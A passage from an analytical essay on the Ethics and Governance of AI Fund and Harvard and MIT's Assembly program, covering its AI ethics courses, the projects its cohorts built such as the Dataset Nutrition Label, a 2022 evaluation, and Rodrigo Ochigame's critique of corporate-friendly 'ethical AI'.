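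The first grants, made later in 2017, totaled $7.6 million, including $5.9 million for the two anchor institutions, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. The work was to begin in three areas: media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. In 2017–18 the Berkman Klein Center also listed global governance as an area, which included narrowing the gap between what companies and governments know about AI.

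The institutions that received most of the money also helped control it. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists Ito, Zittrain and Urs Gasser, the Berkman Klein Center's executive director, among the fund's principals. By 2022 the fund had awarded $23.3 million, about 62% of it to the Center and the Media Lab. These figures come from Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the AI Initiative that year for the Miami Foundation, the fund's fiscal manager.

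### What the courses taught as AI ethics

The 2018 course was part of Assembly, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *2018 Class*. It opened on 2 February with a dinner for "students and Assemblers only", which began a weekend conference at the Media Lab. The course then met on six Tuesday evenings until 10 April, so the cohort took much of it while building its projects.

The syllabus in Ito and Zittrain's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives a good idea of what the organizers meant by AI ethics. One evening was about autonomy and liability, including who is to blame when a partly automated car crashes. The others covered algorithmic bias, the power of companies that hold large amounts of data, explanation and accountability, jobs and regulation, and a final session on morals and "frontiers". Bias had the longest reading list, with separate groups for criminal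 risk scores, predictive policing, credit scoring and image recognition.

The debate over risk scores, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, shows why the subject was hard. Ito and Zittrain assigned two articles about one of these tools, COMPAS. In the first, ProPublica's reporters found that it was biased against black defendants. The second, from the *Washington Post*, argued that the answer was less clear. Much of the disagreement was about what fairness means.

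Suppose police will rearrest 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A tool sorts both groups into high and low risk, and in each group 60% of the high-risk people and 10% of the low-risk people are later rearrested. A high-risk label then means the same thing in both groups, which seems fair. But to do this, the tool has to label 80 people high-risk in the first group and only 20 in the second. Among the people whom police will not rearrest, 64% of the first group and 10% of the second are labeled high-risk, which seems very unfair. A designer can equalize either measure, but no imperfect tool can equalize both when the groups' rearrest rates differ.

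In 2019 Zittrain and Ito replaced the survey with a narrower seminar. According to Bowers (2019), in *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in AI (Spring 2019)*, the seminar examined each of three problems in three steps: diagnosis, prognosis and intervention. The problems were fairness, interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its results) and adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to make a system fail. After the diagnosis classes, Ito wrote that "we have no idea how to define fairness" and that it probably could not be reduced to a formula or a law.

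The seminar is better evidence of the two teachers' thinking than of what the 2019 cohort learned. Unlike the earlier course, it doesn't seem to have been part of Assembly, and the cohort only arrived on 11 March, when the term was well under way.

Long-term or catastrophic risk was a very small part of both courses. In 2018 the required reading for the opening weekend included "The Doomsday Invention", a *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who warned that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. An optional article covered Mark Zuckerberg's quarrel with Elon Musk over the future of AI. None of the six evening classes was about the subject. The 2019 readings for the introductory, diagnosis and intervention classes included nothing on it. Interpretability and adversarial examples also interest researchers who worry about catastrophe, but the seminar's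 notes apply them to sentencing, credit and self-driving cars.

The organizers chose not to build the program around AI safety or alignment, although some members of the cohorts, including Jack Clark and Iason Gabriel, worked on those subjects in their jobs. In February 2017 Gasser told The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that the Center was "less focused on the longer-term risks" of humanlike AI than on systems already affecting people's lives, such as those that help judges set bail.

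### What the cohorts built

The 2018 cohort produced six projects, including a guide for cities buying AI systems. A city should ask for tests or an explanation before it pays for a system, because it may be unable to find out how the system works once it has signed a contract. Zittrain later told Etulain and colleagues that much policy is made in matters like municipal procurement, "even though they might not feel like policy decisions".

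Another team made a tool to protect online photos from facial recognition. Such tools create adversarial examples by changing a photo's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference but software fails to find or identify the face. But a change designed to fool one system may not fool another, or may stop working when a company retrains its software.

The best-known project was the Dataset Nutrition Label. A system trained on unrepresentative data will usually reproduce the data's faults, and developers may not notice until people are using the system. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) proposes a standard summary of a dataset's "ingredients" for developers to read before they train a model, much as shoppers read the label on packaged food.

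The label consists of separate modules, because no single summary suits every kind of data. Some record the file's format, size and license, how many entries are missing, who collected the data and what each variable means. Others calculate averages and ranges, plot pairs of variables against each other, and fit a statistical model that can generate artificial records resembling the real ones. A final module compares a variable with outside figures used as "ground truth", such as a census.

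The team built its prototype on Dollars for Docs, a ProPublica dataset of payments from drug and medical device companies to doctors. Comparing the payments with census figures for the same areas could reveal whether they were concentrated in places with a particular population, which a list of averages would not show. But the comparison depends on the accuracy of the outside data. If a census undercounts a group, a dataset that counts the group correctly will look wrong. The team acknowledged this risk and the difficulty of making one label work for very different datasets.

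The prototype showed that the idea could work on a real dataset, but not that labels lead to better AI. The paper's claims that labels "will drive" better analysis, data collection and models are predictions. Testing them would require comparing the choices of developers who had a label with those of developers who did not.

The team continued after Assembly as the Data Nutrition Project, with a separate grant of $230,000 from the AI Fund. It worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, on data for diagnosing skin disease. Kasia Chmielinski, a member of the 2018 cohort, told Etulain and colleagues that none of the major dermatology datasets the project had assessed was representative of different skin colors. The label was designed to expose this kind of problem. A system trained mainly on pale skin may miss cancers on dark skin. The project was still running in 2022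 with a part-time team. Most prototypes from a four-month program are unlikely to last that long, though this doesn't show that many developers used the label.

AI Blindspot, from the 2019 cohort, was a similar aid, a set of cards to help teams notice where bias could enter an AI system as they planned, built and released it.

### The organizers' case, and the evaluation of it

In their 2017 proposal to the donors, the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab wrote that the people who knew how to build AI were cut off from the people who understood its social and legal effects, and that only a small group of experts understood systems that would affect a very large and uninformed public. Assembly mainly addressed the first problem. The Berkman Klein Center described its purpose as "interdisciplinary collaboration and knowledge transfer", and the projects were meant to put this into practice.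 A lawyer and an engineer can agree in a seminar that a system should be fair, but they are much more likely to notice that they mean different things by "fair" if they have to decide together what a label should measure.

A second argument was about independence. The Knight Foundation wrote that basing the work at two universities would bring in voices that might be missing from industry-led efforts. Zittrain worried that advances in AI would come from whoever had the most data and PhDs, which increasingly meant large companies. On this view, Assembly brought company engineers into a setting where the university chose the questions.

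The 2022 evaluation comes closest to an outside test of these arguments. The Miami Foundation and the donors commissioned it from Caribou Digital, a research and advisory firm, in August 2021. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents and interviewed 30 people: 25 from organizations that had received grants, three from the Center and the Media Lab, and only two from outside organizations. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees and received eight replies. Nobody had set out at the start how the AI Initiative was supposed to produce change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its theory before judging the results against it.

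The evaluators called Assembly a "strong example" of an interdisciplinary approach and credited its AI cohorts with ten frameworks, tools and other solutions. Their evidence for its effect on participants was thin, however. It consisted of the 2019 participant who became a full-time ethicist and a statement by Ania Calderon, an Assembly fellow in 2019–20, that working in a mixed team had led to a new career at the research institute Data & Society. The first example came from a Berkman Klein Center report and the second from Assembly's survey response, so the organizers had selected both, and there was no comparison group.

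The evaluation also cannot separate Assembly's effect from that of the rest of the AI Initiative. It gives separate sums for the Data Nutrition Project and for a $60,000 accelerator that helped teams continue their projects, but it does not give the cost of the main program, which it includes in the Center's $8.3 million. The evaluators appear to have listed the facial recognition tool, under the name "AIEquals", as the Media Lab's own research. They found little evidence that people were using the products the fund had paid for, except those from two media-technology grantees.

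The people the evaluators interviewed disagreed about whether the AI Initiative had achieved its wider aim of building a community. Some thought the Center and the Media Lab had clearly helped to create one. Others saw a healthy field in which computer science and social science had never really come together. The evaluators concluded that the initiative had not produced lasting collaboration between its two anchor institutions.

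### Ochigame's criticism

The most serious criticism of the AI Initiative came from Rodrigo Ochigame, an MIT doctoral student who had worked in it. Ochigame spent fourteen months as a researcher in Ito's AI ethics group and left on 15 August 2019, the day Ito first apologized for his ties to Epstein. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), published in The Intercept, Ochigame argued that the academic language of "ethical AI" served technology companies that wanted to avoid binding restrictions.

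Ochigame divided the possible rules for a technology into three kinds: voluntary principles, moderate laws requiring technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Companies can accept the first two. Large ones may prefer moderate laws to none, because they can afford compliance specialists that smaller competitors can't. Facial recognition was the main example. San Francisco and several other cities had banned its use by government, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington State for a law that would require tests for bias. Research on making facial recognition fairer supports Microsoft's position, whatever the researchers intend, because it treats the technology as something to repair.

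The article's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group that five large technology companies had founded and the Media Lab had joined. In November 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk scores. The draft set minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly, but Ochigame and three colleagues opposed risk scores altogether, partly because arrest records reflect where police look for crime. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito agreed that there was a problem and wrote to a hedge fund chairman that the group's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed.

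These are first-hand claims supported by quoted emails, and they are consistent with the later experience of another member, the digital rights group Access Now. It left the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitude. The article is less convincing when it attributes the whole field to a corporate lobby. Ochigame shows that companies paid for a great deal of research and benefited from its framing, but researchers could have taken up biased risk scores for their own reasons, and ProPublica's 2016 investigation gave them good reason to do so. Ochigame accepted that some of the research was useful and that individuals could be sincere.

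The organizers do not seem to have replied publicly, and Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment. The essay has continued to circulate among critics of the field, and *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprinted it.

The AI Fund's grants partly answer this criticism, however. The fund gave $500,000 to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, and Etulain and colleagues count eight local bans on government face surveillance that its campaign contributed to. Ochigame had cited such bans as the kind of law that companies oppose. The Center and the Media Lab also urged Massachusetts legislators to study the pros and cons of pretrial risk scores more thoroughly, and reported that the legislature changed its bill accordingly. An initiative designed only to protect companies from regulation would be unlikely to have paid for this work,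 though the ACLU grant was only about 2% of what the fund gave away.

In the spring of 2019, Ito's seminar assigned a paper by Ochigame arguing that fairness cannot be reduced to a mathematical property of an algorithm. It paired this with a paper by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and others, who held that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions. Ochigame and Mullainathan both came to debate the question, and Ito (2019), in *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, wrote that the discussion had shown the importance of questioning the assumptions behind a problem. The teachers did bring such criticism into the classroom, but that does not answer Ochigame's complaint that Ito listened to criticism and then carried on as before.

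### How far the charge fits Assembly

Ochigame did not mention Assembly, so applying the argument to it takes care. The funding gives the charge limited support. The AI Fund's donors were foundations and wealthy individuals, and no company was among those named at the launch. But $20 million of the $27 million came from Hoffman and Omidyar Network, whose wealth came from technology, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. The fund's first director, Tim Hwang, had led Google's public policy work on AI. These ties could make some proposals less welcome even if no one gave an instruction, but there is no evidence that a donor influenced an Assembly project.

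Company employees made up about a third of the AI cohorts. The 2018 group included Sarah Holland, a public policy manager at Google, who became a co-author of the Dataset Nutrition Label. The organizers would reply, fairly, that including them was the purpose of the program, since engineers who never meet critics have no reason to change what they build. But this leaves open who was influencing whom, because people who had to return to their employers after four months had a reason to choose projects that those employers could accept.

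The charge fits the projects best. The label and AI Blindspot help developers improve systems they have already decided to build, and companies are free to ignore them. In Ochigame's scheme, they belong with voluntary principles and technical adjustments. The photo tool works against a technology instead of improving it, but it leaves individuals to protect themselves. The guide for cities comes closer to binding rules, because a city can write its demands into a contract and refuse to pay if the seller doesn't meet them.

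The format may explain this pattern better than any corporate strategy. Assembly asked small teams to make something in twelve weeks, which is enough time to finish a prototype but not to pass a law. The format still allowed legal proposals, and the pilot had led to one for a safe harbor for security researchers, which would have taken power away from manufacturers. A voluntary tool can also become the basis for a legal duty. American law requires most packaged food to carry the nutrition panel that gave the label its name, and the label's designers included a public policy agenda in their plans for future work. But until a government requires something similar for data, companies can leave the label off.
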